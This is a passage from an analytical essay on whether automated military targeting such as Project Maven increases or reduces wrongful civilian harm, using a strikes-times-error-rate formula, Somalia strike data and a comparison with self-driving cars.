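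The software would have to compare individual buildings. If it had treated the whole Minab compound as one target, it might have found a naval base and a school at the same place, and a reviewer could have accepted both as correct. An enemy could also protect a missile store by listing it online as a school. When a target matches a school listing, the software should therefore suspend it until an analyst has looked at recent images, rather than remove it automatically.

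That would require enough trained analysts. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

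## Does automation cause more wrongful harm than people would?

People made the worst mistakes in several of the cases so far, including Minab, so taking people out of targeting could reduce wrongful harm even though software also makes errors. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works mainly for the Navy, wanted international talks on autonomous weapons to focus less on process, such as how much control a person has, and more on how many unintended attacks happen. A comparison of automated and human targeting has to include the number of strikes as well as the errors per strike, because automation changes both.

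### The harm formula

The wrongful harm in a campaign is roughly

wrongful harm = number of strikes × error rate × harm per error

The error rate is the share of strikes that are wrongful, and harm per error can be measured as the average number of people a wrongful strike kills. In a hypothetical example, targeting software cuts a staff's error rate from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

| Case | Strikes | Error rate | Deaths per error | Wrongful deaths |
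|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 500 | 4% | 3 | 60 |
| With software, ten times the strikes | 5,000 | 1% | 3 | 150 |
| With software, ten times the strikes, break-even rate | 5,000 | 0.4% | 3 | 60 |
| With software, same targets struck sooner | 500 | 1% | 3 | 15 |

Each strike in the second row is a quarter as likely to be wrong as one in the first, yet wrongful deaths rise from 60 to 150. If the number of strikes grows tenfold, the error rate has to fall to a tenth to keep wrongful strikes level. In the last row, the force strikes a fixed list of 500 targets and stops, so the lower error rate saves 45 lives.

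Which row applies depends on what previously limited the number of strikes. If a commander wants to destroy every air-defence radar in a country, the number of radars limits the target list. If the limit was analysts' time, software removes it and the force can keep adding targets. In his review of Manson's book, Kraus worries that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk. The added targets may also be less certain, because a sensible staff first strikes the targets it is surest of.

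Speed can also change the harm per error. A strike on the first morning of a war may hit people who are still at work or, as at Minab, at school. The formula also leaves out the harm that strikes prevent, which matters a great deal when the target is a missile heading for a city.

### The case for automation

People in combat are tired, frightened and short of information. When Ramos authorised his Rangers to fire on the wrong location in August 2009, they had been fighting in the Afghan mountains for 20 hours, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had already taken casualties. His radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners agreed, but this may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because soldiers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one in any movement. Software does not get tired, and it could have compared the aiming point with the positions of friendly troops.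 Ramos accepts that AI systems might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions.

Uncrewed weapons also remove one reason for shooting too early. If a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, a soldier may fire because he could be killed if he waits. A machine can wait until the driver's intentions are clear, because only the machine would be at risk.

Some software could protect civilians directly. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand real incidents and picked out four promising functions:

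- An object detector watches the area around a target and warns the crew if more people appear, because crews tend to fixate on the target itself.
- A program compares the images behind the estimate of civilian harm with the latest ones and marks changes, such as extra cars beside a house.
- A tracker warns that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following.
- A recognition program looks for protective symbols such as the red cross or red crescent. Australian forces have already tried this in field experiments.

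Protective tools can only stop or delay a strike. A false alarm from one causes a delay and may let a target escape, while a program that wrongly identifies a target can get someone killed. An armed force can therefore make protective tools very sensitive, as long as they don't warn so often that crews start to ignore them.

However, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that armed forces were seeking equipment to protect civilians. Armies bought precision-guided bombs mainly to hit targets more effectively, and a precise bomb does not protect a civilian whom the crew has mistaken for a fighter. The best arguments for automation therefore depend partly on tools that armed forces showed little interest in acquiring, at least in 2022.

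Kraus reports bolder claims by members of the Maven team. One argued that the ten civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software might have saved them by flagging children near the car, but labelling the car correctly would not have helped, because the mistake was about what the car was carrying. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." The false missile track that led a Patriot battery to kill an American pilot in 2003 is a counterexample.

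### The case against

Besides the growth in volume, critics point to errors shared by every copy of a model. Engineers can correct every copy overnight, whereas retraining a thousand soldiers takes months, but this advantage depends on somebody noticing the error and halting the strikes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause matters more with automated targeting than without it because the next strike may repeat the same error.

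Another objection is that automation weakens individual responsibility. After the shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. By contrast, an officer who reviewed Maven's detections described the work to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Renic and Schwarz, scholars of the ethics of war, argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse.

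This could raise the error rate if reviewers question fewer of the software's proposals because they feel it has already decided. No public study has measured whether it does. Personal responsibility didn't prevent Ramos's mistake, although it meant that everyone knew immediately who had decided and why. Some critics object regardless of error rates. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, holds that responsibility in war remains a human affair and that people should ask whether their present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make a weapon comply with the law.

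Ramos wants machines to inform the decision to kill but not to make it. In his view, soldiers in close combat infer intentions from context and social cues, while AI only compares inputs with patterns it has learned. But in the case he presents, an experienced leader with good information judged wrongly, which counts against this argument. The case does support his recommendation that software look for contradictions and a person decide what they mean. He also claims that AI can never replace human judgement in ground combat, but he relies on examples and offers no measurements that would settle it.

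### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct public comparison of civilian harm with and without military AI comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Airwars compiles its records from military statements, Somali news reports, photographs and social media, according to the military news site The War Horse. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last is derived from them.

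| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About × 1.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

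Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that caused harm also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 31 of 153, but this could be chance. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this wide would appear about a quarter of the time. The figures also cover all civilian harm, including harm to bystanders near a genuine target, so they do not measure wrongful strikes alone.

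The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let less senior commanders approve strikes. About nine months of the "before" period therefore fell under the looser rules. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) examines reported civilian casualties from strikes on 16 October and 12 November 2017, after the rules changed but before Maven arrived. A better analysis would divide the four years into three periods to see whether harm had already jumped in the spring of 2017.

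The software may also have been little used. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found Maven useless at first and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". They found some uses for it later. Maven was therefore disconnected for part of the "after" period, which weakens the case that it caused the rise and also makes the figures a poor test of whether it could have reduced harm. More than half of the early detections were wrong, even though engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia.

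In later years, the number of strikes seems to have depended mainly on the president. Common Dreams (2022), an American news site, reported that US forces had bombed Somalia at least 16 times between President Biden's inauguration and August 2022, and that Airwars had identified civilian casualties in only one of those attacks. A later Common Dreams article cited a count of 63 strikes in 2019 and 51 in all four of Biden's years, although Maven was spreading through the US military during that time. Under Trump the number rose again, to at least 104 in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026).

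Estimates of civilian deaths vary by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only those that the US military has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The military admits five. Shabibi's two totals add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' lower figure for the whole campaign, so his analysis apparently includes less certain reports. If local reporting improved as the campaign grew, recorded deaths would have risen faster than actual deaths. Checking this against official figures has become harder because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

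Secrecy causes the greatest difficulty, because outsiders rarely know which strikes used AI. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. In the war with Iran, Hudson writes, citing Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, so there are hardly any strikes without it for comparison. The Somalia figures count against any claim that AI made that campaign visibly safer for civilians, but they can't show that it made the campaign more dangerous.

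### The comparison with self-driving cars

Supporters of military autonomy sometimes compare it with self-driving cars, which only need to be safer than human drivers to save lives. This is a fair standard, but applying it requires data that armed forces either do not have or do not publish.

| What the comparison needs | Driving | War |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to risk | Companies log the miles each car drives | Armed forces publish some totals of strikes, but not how many objects the software examined |
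| A count of errors | Crashes leave visible damage, and police and insurers record many of them | The attacker may record a civilian as an enemy |
| A human baseline | People drive on the same streets | Few known strikes are comparable except for the software |
| Stable conditions | Streets change slowly, and few people try to cause a crash | The enemy hides, sets up decoys and adapts |
| Outside checks | Regulators and courts can demand records | Target files and logs are usually secret |

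A car that reaches its destination without hitting anything has done its job, whereas a wrongful strike can look just like a successful one.

The comparison also needs a large number of strikes. Suppose people get 2 per cent of strikes wrong and software halves this to 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind and would have to know whether each one was wrongful. The Iran campaign was large enough, but nobody has published a record of which strikes were wrongful.

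An armed force could compare the mistakes of teams with and without the software, without striking anyone, by having them work through recorded missions whose true outcome is known. This would measure the error rate but not the growth in the number of strikes, which depends on how commanders use the time they save. More strikes could offset a lower error rate, just as driverless cars that crash half as often per mile would cause as many crashes as before if cheap rides doubled the miles people travel.

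### Where automation is best and worst supported

Missile defence offers the best case for automatic fire. A ballistic missile follows a distinctive path, and a person who takes a minute to decide may decide too late. Holding fire can kill more people than firing by mistake. During a heavy attack, most objects on such a path are missiles. The number of incoming missiles also limits the number of shots, so faster software doesn't create more targets.

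Ramos would accept autonomous weapons in uncluttered surroundings such as high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace, and he calls telling objects apart in the sky "straightforward". But the Patriot batteries, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg all shot down the wrong aircraft, which suggests it is harder than that. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong while missiles are arriving but much weaker on a quiet night when friendly jets are returning. Commanders need to be able to switch it on and off as the traffic changes, and crews need to understand what each setting does.

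Buildings on a target list that staff prepared long before a war fall in between. People have time to decide, and software can help by searching for evidence that contradicts the file on each building. Using software reduces harm if commanders spend the time saved on checking, but it may increase harm if they use that time to lengthen the list.

The evidence for automation is weakest in ground combat among civilians. Civilians far outnumber real targets, fighters dress and move like everyone else, and whether someone is a target often depends on what they intend to do. A mistaken shot at a crowded house can kill a whole family. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not read subtle behavioural cues, weigh whether an attack is proportionate, or talk to someone to calm a situation. A soldier who is unsure about a figure in a doorway can shout a warning and watch how the person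 responds. In this setting, the evidence is much stronger for software that warns the soldier of a child behind the door than for software that chooses whom to shoot.
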